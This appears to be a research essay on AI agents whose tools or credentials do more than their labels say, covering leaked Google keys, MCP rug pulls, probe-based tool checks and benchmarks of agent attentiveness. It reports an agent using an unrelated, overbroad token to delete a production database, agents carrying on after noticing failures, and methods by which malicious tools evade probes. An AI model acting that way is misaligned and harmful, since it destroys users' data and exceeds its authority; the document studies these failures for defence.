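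Google API keys gained access that no list of operations would have shown. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request. For years, Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secrets, and developers followed its instructions to paste them into public web pages. According to Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, an unrestricted key works for every service switched on in its Google Cloud project. If a colleague later switched on Gemini, Google's AI service, the old Maps key could also read files the company had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges there, and Google didn't warn the key's owner.

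Leon, of Truffle Security, a company that finds leaked credentials, found 2,863 such keys in a November 2025 archive of public web pages. One was on a Google product's own site and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, then reclassified it as a bug. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays a developer's report of $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a key's theft. Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini on 19 June 2026, and its documentation gave September 2026 as the date for rejecting all keys of the old type.

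The rule behind these keys was always "every service switched on in this project". Like the rule behind Azure's Reader role, it can gain operations without anyone editing it. In the Google case, someone at the customer widened the key's reach, probably without knowing that the Maps key existed. The customer could have found the problem by reviewing which services were switched on or, as Leon did, by sending Gemini a request with the Maps key to see whether it worked.

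Vendors also narrow permissions. Solanki and colleagues describe how Android's two storage permissions, READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE and WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, once gave apps access to all of a phone's shared storage. Android 10 introduced a scheme that limits apps to particular files and folders, and Android 11 made it mandatory. Android 10 also let users allow an app to access their location only while they are using it. Changes like these usually bring what a permission allows closer to what a user would expect from its label, but they can still mislead a researcher, because a permission map for an old version of Android will overstate what an app can do on a new phone. At least seven versions of Android's programming interface have been in use at any time since 2014, so the same permission can also mean different things on two phones on the same day.

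### Rug pulls, pinning and renewed consent

The changes described so far were all accidents or ordinary business. In a *rug pull*, a provider deliberately changes a tool after users have approved it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists rug pulls as a separate threat and points out that MCP does not require a check that a server's content has not changed.

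*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes an invented tool called Daily Wallpaper, which asks for permission to use the internet and change the desktop background. For some weeks it does only that. Then its provider changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The tool still reports its version as 1.0, so the host never asks the user to approve it again.

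The standard defence is *pinning*, which means recording a version of the tool, or a hash of its definition, and refusing to run anything else without a new decision. ETDI, a proposed extension to MCP, adds digital signatures and a fixed procedure for asking again:

1. The provider writes a definition with the tool's name, description, input format, version and required permissions, and signs it with a private key.
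2. The client uses the provider's public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the definition since.
3. If the user has approved this version before, the client hashes the definition and compares the result with the hash it saved then. If they differ, it asks the user again.
4. If the version is new, the client asks the user to approve it. If it is older than the approved one, the client follows a preset policy, such as a warning or a block.
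5. After approval, the client saves the new version, hash and permissions.

This procedure would catch a provider who added "read documents" to a tool's permissions or rewrote its description. It might not catch Daily Wallpaper. If the provider changes only the code, the definition stays the same, so the signature is valid, the hash matches, and nothing prompts the client to request approval again.

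Bhatt and colleagues offer two further protections. A definition can include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal list of its operations with their inputs and outputs. The hash would reveal a new operation, but a wallpaper tool can search documents in the background without adding one. The host can also hold a tool to the permissions in its definition. That would stop Daily Wallpaper if something on the computer blocked it from opening documents, but many local MCP tools run with all the user's rights, and nothing would block a tool running that way.

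The paper is a design proposal and contains no test of how many harmful changes ETDI catches. If registry entries change about as often as signed definitions would, a person with 20 average servers would be asked to approve changes to two or three of them each month, and to some of those several times. Most changes would be routine releases. Users who already approve nearly every prompt would probably approve these too, including the occasional harmful change.

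Pinning a version number gives less protection than it seems to. A user can pin a program they install themselves, but its components may still change, as happened with the reinstalled servers in the census. With a remote server, the operator decides which code runs and which version number to report. A hash of the definition works in both cases but covers only the server's description of its tools.

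### How many test calls are enough?

Behavioural probes avoid this problem by ignoring a tool's own description. Chen and colleagues' program, ProbeID, uses them to tell an original tool from impostors with copied descriptions. It can also check whether a single tool has changed.

When someone first approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 calls that fit the tool's input format and saves the responses. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, from each response. Before a later use, it repeats a secret random selection of those calls and scores each new response from 0 (matches the saved one) to 1 (completely different). If the average score is too high, it blocks the tool. If there are several candidate tools, it selects the one with the lowest average, or selects none if the two lowest averages are too close.

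The number of probes it needs depends on the *margin*, γ, which is the difference between the true average scores of the original and the closest impostor. Suppose there are N candidates and ProbeID sends m probes to each. Random selection can make a measured average too high or too low. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given candidate's average is off by γ/2 or more is at most

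$$2e^{-2m(\gamma/2)^2}$$

If every average is off by less than γ/2, the original must come out lowest. The chance that at least one of the N averages is off by more is at most N times the expression above. Requiring this to be less than an acceptable error rate, δ, and solving for m gives Chen and colleagues' bound:

$$m > \frac{2}{\gamma^2} \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

For a margin γ of 0.2, ten candidates and a 5% error rate, 2/γ² is 50 and the logarithm of 400 is about 5.99, so ProbeID must send about 300 probes to each candidate, or about 3,000 calls in total. Doubling the number of candidates raises the requirement only to about 335 probes each. Detecting subtler differences takes many more, since halving the margin raises the requirement to about 1,200 probes each.

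The 300 probes are enough only if the original is among the candidates and ProbeID has to pick one. If ProbeID is allowed to pick none, the researchers' guarantee that it will still return the original requires about 1,200 probes at the same margin. About 185 probes are enough to check whether one familiar tool has changed, because there is only one candidate.

Even 185 is far more than many tools need, because these bounds allow for tools whose answers vary from call to call. If a tool always gives the same answer to the same question, a single different answer proves that something has changed. If a new version answers 20% of questions differently, the chance that 14 random probes all miss the change is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Chen and colleagues tested this on a live tool that adds numbers, with an impostor that was wrong on 30% of inputs. Eight random probes identified the original in 93%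 of trials, close to the 94% the formula predicts.

In the census, 16 of the 59 tools gave varying answers to identical questions from the start, so a rule requiring exact matches would reject them immediately. Chen and colleagues also applied a more tolerant rule to the last round of the census. This rule counts exact matches but allows for each tool's normal variation. With at most 32 probes per tool, it rejected three of the seven tools that had changed. It accepted the other four, but three of those had only one recorded probe each, too few for the rule to reject any tool.

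### Wrong answers in successful tasks

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the checks would protect an agent. They took 16 tasks from the benchmark MCP-Bench that use servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical formulas and scientific computing. An open model, Qwen2.5-32B, did the tasks with the genuine servers and with altered ones, in each case once with ProbeID and once without. The altered servers had the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. Afterwards, they sent the agent's calls to the genuine servers as well, and counted an answer as corrupted if the genuine server gave a different one.

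| With altered servers | No check | ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls compared with the genuine server | 1,476 | 1,159 |
| Corrupted answers | 93 | 20 |
| Tasks with a corrupted answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Tasks that the benchmark rated successful | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

With the genuine servers, ProbeID refused nothing and no answers were corrupted. Across three runs of each version of the test, the number of corrupted answers varied a little, but the number of affected tasks was always 15 without the check and 9 with it.

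The benchmark rated every task a success, even when the agent had received wrong values. The same model did the tasks and judged the results, which may have made it lenient. But a judge that reads only the finished answer has no obvious way to tell that a unit conversion or a body mass index is wrong. A company that tracked only how many tasks its agents completed would have seen no sign that its tools had changed.

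The corrupted answers that got past ProbeID came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. ProbeID's probes used made-up names, so the genuine and altered servers both replied that no such matrix existed. The other tool converts many units in one call. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, and none involved a conversion that the altered server got wrong. Both tools passed with a perfect score, and repeating the same probes wouldn't have helped. Someone who understood the tools could easily have written better probes, such as a call that stores a matrix followed by one that requests its determinant.

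In the run with genuine servers, ProbeID made about 135,000 probe calls for its checks, while the agent made 1,417 calls of its own. ProbeID needed so many mostly because it used a cautious scoring method that gives partial credit for similar answers. When the researchers counted any difference as a full mismatch, 32 probes per check left 8 tasks affected instead of 9, with about a fifteenth as many probe calls. They tried this after seeing the earlier results, so it still needs a test on new tools.

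A provider who wants to deceive users could also try to recognise the probes. Chen and colleagues found that an impostor could evade detection by a fixed set of probes every time by answering those probes correctly. Drawing probes at random from a secret collection prevents this for a while, but ProbeID sends them to the server, where the provider can record them and learn the correct answers. The researchers say their guarantees don't cover this.

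### Effects that never appear in a response

Suppose ProbeID had recorded query_user_profile when it only read data, and the tool's author then added the line that updates last_access. The tool would still return the same name and email address for every user, so ProbeID would give it a perfect score, and the definition's hash would still match. If the tool runs on a remote server, neither check would reveal that it had started writing data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give a worse example, a tool that secretly sends a user's message history elsewhere while returning the same responses as before.

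ProbeID would easily catch the version that deletes the record, because it returns "ok" instead of a name and an address. But by then the probes would have deleted the records they looked up. Sending 185 probes for different users could delete 185 customers' records. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend sending probes only to read-only tools or test copies. On a live service, testers would have to trust a tool's read-only label in order to test whether the label is still accurate.

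In a test copy, probes can reveal some side effects if a later call can read what an earlier one changed. Chen and colleagues built a storage tool that overwrites old values and an impostor that ignores attempts to overwrite them. Writing a value, trying to replace it and reading back the result distinguished the two tools in every trial. This would also work for last_access if another tool on the server returned that field. It would fail if the field were called "updated_at", because ProbeID discards fields with that name as ordinary timestamps.

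Probes can also test permissions if some of them are calls the service should refuse. The researchers made a tool that returns a secret only to callers with a valid token, and an impostor that accepts any token. Half of their probes used invalid tokens, and the impostor answered all of them. The probes would have missed an impostor that refused every invalid token except a secret one known to the attacker. Still, this kind of probe would have warned a company about its Google keys. A monthly request to Gemini with the Maps key should fail, and the first success would show that the key's permissions had expanded.

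None of this helps with a tool that copies data to an outsider, because later calls to the same server may show no trace of the copying. If the tool runs on the user's computer, a program that monitors network connections might detect the upload. If it runs on a remote server, the data has already left the user's control before the server copies it, and only the server's operator can see where it goes next.

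## Testing whether agents notice

Snapshots, code comparisons and probes are outside checks. An agent that calls query_user_profile sees only the tool's name and description, its own request and the response. Only experiments can show whether an agent would notice that the lookup had started writing to the database, and those experiments are easy to design badly.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers should confirm that the mismatch is real by reading the code or comparing snapshots. Otherwise they can't tell whether an agent's suspicion is correct. They also need a record of everything the agent could see. If query_user_profile returns the same name and email address whether or not it updates last_access, no agent could detect the update from the response, so a score of zero wouldn't be evidence that the agent is bad at noticing mismatches.

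The same tasks also have to run with a tool that does only what its description says, because some agents report problems even when there are none. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and made one tool call go wrong in each test run. In one version, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of these runs, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of control runs, where the call worked properly.

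Let r be the rate of complaints when something is wrong, b the rate when nothing is, and d the share of faults the agent really notices. If an agent that misses a fault complains as often as it would have anyway, then r = d + (1 − d)b, so

$$d = \frac{r - b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44$$

Without the control, a reader would have concluded that agents noticed more than half of the wrong values.

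Noticing a problem and acting on it need separate scores, because an agent can notice a problem and continue anyway, or change its behavior without noticing one. Task success can't replace either score. In the ProbeID test, agents received wrong values in nearly every task, but the benchmark still rated every task a success.

Several benchmarks test whether agents show restraint when the labels are accurate. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) offered 11 models a choice of narrow and broad tools in 544 scenarios where any of the tools would do. Six models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios, often after a narrow one had failed for an unrelated reason. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as the request needed. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 12.8% of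 runs that achieved the user's goal also made unauthorised changes. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 135 pairs of scenarios, where an agent should carry out a request in one scenario and refuse it in the other. Ten models got both scenarios right in 5.8% of pairs when they had no information about who was allowed to do what, and in 49% when they had it. An agent could pass all these tests by reading carefully and believing what it read, but that approach would fail if a label were false.

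### What models infer from names

A model can notice that a permission does something unexpected only if it has first predicted what the permission does. Xu tested how much six frontier models, each from a different vendor, could infer from permission names. Each model received a task and the full set of competing minimal grants for it, and had to pick one grant. The test used 98 such sets, drawn from Microsoft's and Google's tables.

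When the models saw only the names, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6%. About a quarter of the picks fell in between, so many sets must have had three or more options. Guessing would probably have found the narrowest grant less than half the time, so the names helped only a little.

When Xu also told the models how many operations each grant covered, they picked the narrowest grant 79.9% of the time. Three of the models now did so in at least 95.9% of decisions, so they had apparently just lacked the information. The other three did so in 53.1% to 76.5%. They may sometimes have had a reason, since a grant with more operations can change less data. But for 12.9% of all picks, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one, compared with 32.3% when the models had only the names.

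In a second experiment, Xu mixed minimal grants with larger ones for 285 Microsoft Graph tasks and told the models to choose the grant that added the least authority. They chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the narrowest in only 74.1%. The 99.0% probably overstates how well the models understood the permissions, because some of the larger options were a minimal grant plus one extra permission. A model can reject those by comparing the lists, without knowing what any permission does.

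### Accurate hints and requests for permission

MCP's hints give a model much more direct information about what to expect. Kovalenko and Redchych added accurate read-only, destructive and idempotent hints to BFCL's function descriptions, based on the effects they had found by running the functions. They ran eight models on the leaderboard's 800 conversations, with and without the hints. Seven were open models with at most 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, xLAM-2-3B, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, Hammer2.1-7B, Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.2-8B. The eighth was Claude Haiku 5.5.

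The hints changed average accuracy by at most 1.9 points for any of the eight models. Unrequested destructive calls, which the hints should have reduced, fell slightly for three models and rose for the other five. With the hints, Haiku made 193 of these calls instead of 201, and Falcon3-7B made 464 instead of 366.

This is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. The researchers didn't tell the models what to do with the hints or test an explicit instruction, and seven of the eight models are small. Users also asked for most of the destructive calls in these conversations, so a model could read every hint, believe it and still be right to go ahead.

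BFCL's scripted user normally doesn't answer questions. Kovalenko and Redchych built a version that does, and ran the same eight models with it, plus Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a quarter of the conversations. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, no model completed more than six while getting a "yes" from the user before every such call. Haiku had the highest confirmation rate, at 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls, or 3.8%. Sonnet's rate was 1.2%, and none of the others exceeded 1.4%. Haiku mostly asked for clarification rather than permission, and the answers raised its accuracy by 4.4 points.

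A model may know that a call is destructive and still skip the confirmation, since a user who has just written "cancel my booking" might find "Shall I cancel it?" tiresome. The standard leaderboard also penalises asking. In the researchers' earlier work, a model they had trained to confirm destructive calls lost about 1.5 points on that leaderboard because its questions went unanswered.

### Warnings at the moment of the call

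*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests five models on game-like tasks in which the agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can lock the fact it needs to change. Like query_user_profile, reading a record has a side effect, but the rules of the game disclose it.

Only DeepSeek Flash mostly avoided the trap record. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each read it in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. In a control version without the lock, Luna, Haiku and Sonnet played optimally, so the tasks weren't simply too hard for them. After reading a trap record, they almost always gave up on the change or tried it while predicting that it would fail. They could work out the consequence of reading the record, but usually only after they had read it.

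A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these three models' trap reads. Putting the same reminder on every record prevented most of them, but nothing helped GPT-4o-mini.

Reminders worked for Haiku in one experiment, but hints had no effect on it in the other. One possible reason is that a reminder appears on a record when the model is deciding whether to read, while a hint is part of a long list of function descriptions. Another possible reason is that a trap read ruins the model's own task, whereas an unrequested deletion often doesn't.

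*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) also found that a signal from the tool matters. It tested agents that were about to make an irreversible change to a customer's account when another customer's record also matched. The newest models looked for a second record only when a tool signalled that there was one. On the retail tasks, the two newest models still made 14 changes after flagging the account as a concern, ten of them after the user had given an answer that didn't distinguish between the two records.

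### Tools that stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) changed which tools worked while agents were using them. The agents scheduled meetings over 90 turns, with three groups of five lookup tools that took the same inputs and did the same job. Only one group worked at a time. At certain points the working group changed, without an announcement or a change to any name or description. Each run also had control branches in which the working group stayed the same.

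The first two columns of figures below compare those controls with a change to a group that had never worked before. The last two cover all such changes, first with the agent's usual instructions and then with an added instruction to switch groups as soon as a tool fails.

| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed after the change | Turns that never tried the working group | The same, when told to switch |
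|---|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 60% | 34% | 44% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 66% | 36% | 0% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 39% | 61% | 52% |
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 18% | 0% |

Every failed call returned a failure message, so the agents could hardly have missed the failures. In one run, deepseek-v4-pro had kept using the first group of tools since the start, although they had been failing for 25 turns. Its reasoning at the next change includes the words "All failed." It then took a meeting time from a time zone tool, drafted the email and finished with "Done." It did the same for the next 25 turns, with only the names and dates changing. In another run, mimo-v2.5 named the tools that had failed, tried them again and never tried the third group, but it did tell the user that it had found no availability.

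These agents detected the failure and carried on. The results with the added instruction support that reading for deepseek-v4-pro and gpt-5.5, which stopped missing the working group once they had a rule for what to do after a failure. A clearer message that the tool was temporarily unavailable barely changed how accurately either followed the working group, although Ye tried it in only a few runs. The instruction didn't help the other two models, and it is harder to say what they lacked.

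gpt-5.5 completed most turns by a different route. It kept calling several groups at once, so the working one was usually among them. That is a sensible precaution when tools are unreliable, but a poor one when they have hidden side effects, because each extra call could cause another.

### Wrong answers that look right

A tool whose effects have changed may return no error. In Kraishan's runs, agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error, or 88% after the same correction for false alarms. When it returned plausible but wrong values, the corrected figure was 44%. The six models were older, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so the gap may be smaller now.

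Kraishan then told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this made no difference. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a broken calculator and found that prompting did help them learn to doubt its answers. Kraishan suggests that judging one output on request may be easier than spotting a bad one in the middle of a task.

It isn't clear whether more reasoning helps. Kraishan found that reasoning models reported problems 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. But *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found that removing an agent's written reasoning raised the rate of confident wrong answers by 8.3 points. The four agents it tested often accepted bad data on first sight and built an answer on it. The two results could both be right, because Kraishan compared separately trained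 models, while the other study removed reasoning from the same agent.

Two papers from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, studied what agents do after receiving a wrong value. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took question-answering runs that had succeeded, replaced one important tool output with a faulty one, and let the agent continue with tools that worked. Across three models, 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged still reached the right answer. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, and in only about a third did it both reach the right answer and acknowledge the error.

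In a silent recovery, the agent may have noticed the conflict and preferred the better source without saying so. Or it may have noticed nothing, and either found the answer in a later search or already known it. The agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed wrong evidence that was well written, which suggests that in many silent recoveries they noticed nothing.

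In *Sell Me This Stock*, eight models gave investment advice over 23 turns, once with accurate data and once with manipulated risk scores. With the manipulated data, they recommended stocks that didn't suit the user's stated risk tolerance in 65% to 99% of turns. When they cited a risk score, they repeated the false one verbatim 80% of the time. Most of the time, the agents showed no sign of detecting the manipulation. Claude Sonnet caught it in about 2% of turns but didn't change its recommendations.

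The researchers added a check against the model's own knowledge, which flagged the bad data in 99% to 100% of turns on one frontier model, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall. Scoring only whether the model noticed the bad data would have made the check look successful.

Kraishan's results are less clear on whether noticing helps. Agents that reported a problem ended up in the right state 55.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for agents that didn't. Some faults are easier to recover from than others, which hides part of the effect. Among runs with the same type of fault, noticing was associated with better recovery, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

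### How well people do

Human performance is a low standard for judging how well agents read permissions. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow.

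The attention figure has no close equivalent for agents, because a model receives every description in full, whether or not it uses the information. The comprehension figure is closer to Xu's test of permission names, but the questions were too different to compare the scores. The survey also covered Android's real permission labels, so it doesn't show how many people would have noticed a false one.

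### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test in which an agent encounters a tool whose label understates its effect. Kraishan's tools returned wrong values but left the underlying data as a normal call would have. In Zhang's test, reads had lasting effects, but the agents knew the rule. In Ye's test, tools that had worked stopped working, which took authority away from the agents instead of adding it.

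Such a test wouldn't need much new machinery. Suppose a user asks an agent for five customers' email addresses and adds that nothing in the customer table may change. The agent has query_user_profile, in one of four versions:

| Version | Description | What the response shows | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only | A lookup | An old last_access time | Finish all five lookups |
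| Updates last_access openly | A lookup that records the access | The time of the call | Ask before the first lookup |
| Updates last_access secretly, with a trace | A lookup | The time of the call | Stop after a lookup or two and tell the user |
| Updates last_access secretly, without a trace | A lookup | Only the name and email address | Nothing in the response could warn it |

A single recent time is weak evidence, since a colleague might have just opened the same record. By the second or third customer, the pattern should be hard to attribute to colleagues, and the agent still has lookups left to cancel. The researchers can therefore score whether it mentions or investigates the times separately from whether it stops.

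The open version helps distinguish agents that don't notice a hidden update from those that would notice it but carry on anyway. If an agent uses a tool that openly records each access, against the user's instruction, it probably wouldn't have stopped for a hidden update even if it had seen one. The version without a trace measures how often agents raise the alarm with no evidence available to them.

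Siu and colleagues' pairing would suit the first and third versions. An agent would pass only if it finished the job with the read-only tool and stopped with the one that secretly writes, so an agent that always stopped or always continued would fail. Kraishan scored agents on what they wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. To catch such cases, the researchers could ask the agent at the end of every run whether any tool had done more than its description said. They would have to ask in all four versions, because the question itself can make an agent suspicious.

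If agents report problems in 27% of runs when nothing is wrong, as Kraishan's did, the test would also need about 340 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 37%. Those runs would need to cover many different tools, because repeating the same few tasks would provide less information. BFCL's simulators could supply these tools, since Kovalenko and Redchych have already recorded what all 128 functions change. The simplest experiment would repeat their hints test with some of the hints deliberately wrong.

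## Deciding who should be expected to notice

Experiments can show how often agents notice that a tool or credential does more than its label suggests, but they can't show whether agents should notice. That depends on what an agent could have seen, how much effort checking would have taken, and who else could have caught the problem. A deletion in April 2026 is a useful case because the customer and the vendor both published accounts of it.

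### A token for managing domain names

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of its systems for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account by PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports that the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. The agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domain names, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API. The volume held the production database, so a single request deleted the database and, as far as PocketOS could see, its recent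 backups.

Farrant (2026) reports in the Euronews article *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane said the following Monday that PocketOS had its data back. Abdelwahab confirms the request, the token's account-wide access and the recovery in a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

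The customer and the vendor disagree about the tokens. Crane wrote that Railway had no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, and blames a creation process that didn't make clear which to pick. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where the holder can act but not which operations it can use. The domain names presumably belonged to production services, so even the narrowest suitable token might have let its holder delete production storage.

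Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's web dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

| Party | What it could have seen beforehand | What it probably couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A staging task, a token in an unrelated file, an operation named volumeDelete, Railway's documentation | The token's original purpose, unless the file mentioned it |
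| Cursor, the host | The full command before it ran | How far the token's access extended |
| PocketOS | What it had created the token for, and where it kept it | The token's reach, since Crane reports no warning at creation |
| Railway | Everything the token allowed, and the missing delay in the API | The task, and whether the caller was a person, a script or an agent |

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also said it hadn't read Railway's documentation on volumes or checked whether the volume was shared between environments. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, because the model writes it afterwards and may make up a plausible story. But a session log would show whether the agent had looked anything up.

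The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track changes to code. Read literally, the rule didn't cover a request to a hosting company, but few people would take that as permission to delete a database.

### The case for expecting the agent to notice

The argument for a duty on the agent has four premises:

1. The gap was visible to the agent.
2. Checking was cheap compared with the harm at stake.
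3. The agent could stop or ask.
4. No one else was better placed to catch the problem.

An agent can't pay damages, so a duty to notice is in practice a standard that developers have to build and test for, not a way of blaming the software. According to Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

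Hindsight is the main problem with claiming that a gap was visible. After an accident, everyone knows which sentence in the documentation mattered, but the agent would have had to find it among thousands of pages about operations it never used. So a gap should count as visible only if a careful reader would come across it while preparing for the call, for example on the operation's reference page. The PocketOS case meets this test easily, since the operation's name was accurate and the agent knew its task concerned staging. It could have asked Railway which environment the volume belonged to.

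Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the chance p that the call does more than the agent expects, the chance k that the check would reveal this, and the resulting harm H. A check that costs c is worthwhile if

$$c < p \cdot k \cdot H$$

Suppose one call in 1,000 has an unexpected effect, each such effect would cause a $20,000 loss, and a check would reveal half of them. The check is worth up to $10, enough to justify a lot of reading and probably a question to the user. If the only harm is a ten-cent loss from a stray timestamp, the check is worth a small fraction of a cent.

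One objection to the formula is that it treats each check as separate. An agent may make thousands of calls a day, and every question makes the user a little less likely to read the next one carefully. This is a strong reason to limit questions but a much weaker reason to limit lookups, which use only computing time. An agent should therefore look things up first, and ask only when doubt remains and the harm could be serious.

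Many agents run when nobody is there to answer, but they can still stop. When Yao and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex CLI without an interactive user and told it to delete a note, it refused the call because no one could approve it. Stopping a half-finished job can do damage, which is a reason to check before the first irreversible step. A hidden side effect is harder to handle because it happens before there is any sign of it, so the agent can at best stop before the next call.

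The claim that no one else was better placed to notice is the weakest of the four. The author of a server knows what its code does, the vendor knows what a token gives access to, and the host can block a call. But none of them necessarily knows the task. Railway couldn't tell that this deletion was part of a job in staging, and a server normally can't read the user's conversation. The agent has the request, the description and the response together at the time of the call. This supports the weaker claim that the agent had information no one else had at the time, which allows several parties to share the duty to notice.

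*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) applies Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions. Under the theory's Downstream Principle, whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. For example, someone who throws a ball can't make anyone else catch it. An agent is downstream of its tools, so if a tool misreports its results, the agent has to reject them.

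This principle works for wrong answers but not for hidden writes, since an agent can reject a result but not an effect that has already happened. It also applies in the other direction. A tool is downstream of the agent's request, and Burgess holds it responsible for allowing the access. On that reading, Railway is responsible for accepting the deletion and the agent for sending it. Burgess makes an exception for tools that don't make their best effort to keep their advertised promises, so a carelessly false label shifts some of the responsibility back to whoever wrote it.

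Some developers already accept part of this duty. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects and asking clarifying questions among the ways to reduce mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies these methods to agents that fill in missing details on their own. A model can control only the side effects that it can foresee or detect.

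### Two tools with identical descriptions

Suppose two servers each offer query_user_profile with the same name, description and input format. One only reads, and the other also updates last_access. The user has forbidden changes, so the agent should call only the first tool.

An agent that knows only the request and the description receives exactly the same information in both cases. Whatever its reasoning, it must have the same chance, a, of calling either tool. It is right with probability a when the tool is honest and 1 − a when it isn't. If the two tools are equally common, its overall chance of being right is

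$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The answer is the same however cautious the agent is and however capable its model is. If the server's responses also match, the agent's information is still identical after every call, so the argument covers the whole session. Comparing responses from test calls fails on such tools for the same reason.

An agent can still act sensibly without telling the tools apart. Let q be the share of tools with this description that have the hidden effect, B the benefit of a clean call, and H the net harm of a bad one. Calling is worthwhile if

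$$(1 - q)B > qH$$

If q is 5%, the agent should go ahead as long as the harm is less than 19 times the benefit. It would make a routine lookup that might leave a timestamp and decline one that might lose the customer table. This rule makes the agent cautious but doesn't help it notice which tool is dishonest, so it refuses the honest tool as often as the dishonest one. To tell them apart, it needs evidence beyond the description, such as the source code, a test record or a response that differs.

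### A duty for each kind of gap

What an agent could reasonably notice therefore depends on where the evidence is.

| Where the gap is visible | Example | Should the agent notice? | Reasonable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation or general knowledge | Creating a calendar event emails the guests | Yes, when the effect matters | Look up a consequential operation before using it, and ask if it goes beyond the request |
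| The response | A lookup returns a last_access time from a few seconds ago | Yes, after a call or two | Stop repeating the call and tell the user |
| The changed state only | A lookup updates a field that only another tool can show | Only if the user has forbidden changes or the harm could be serious | Read the state back, if the agent already has access to it |
| Nowhere the agent can look | A remote server copies the data to an outsider | No | Don't vouch for what nobody has checked |

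An agent that relies on documentation that turns out to be wrong, as Microsoft's was for the Managed Applications Reader role, has done what should be expected of it. The PocketOS deletion is different, because Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Even without that warning, general knowledge should have been enough for the agent to recognize that deleting storage is a drastic response to a credential mismatch.

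It is reasonable to expect agents to notice gaps that are visible in the response, but they don't do so reliably. Agents often miss a plausible wrong value, and some carry on after noticing one, so a company can't rely on the agent's attention alone. A fairer minimum is to expect an agent to notice the problem with the version of query_user_profile that deletes the record and returns "ok". An agent that asks for an email address and gets "ok" has an obvious reason not to try the next customer.

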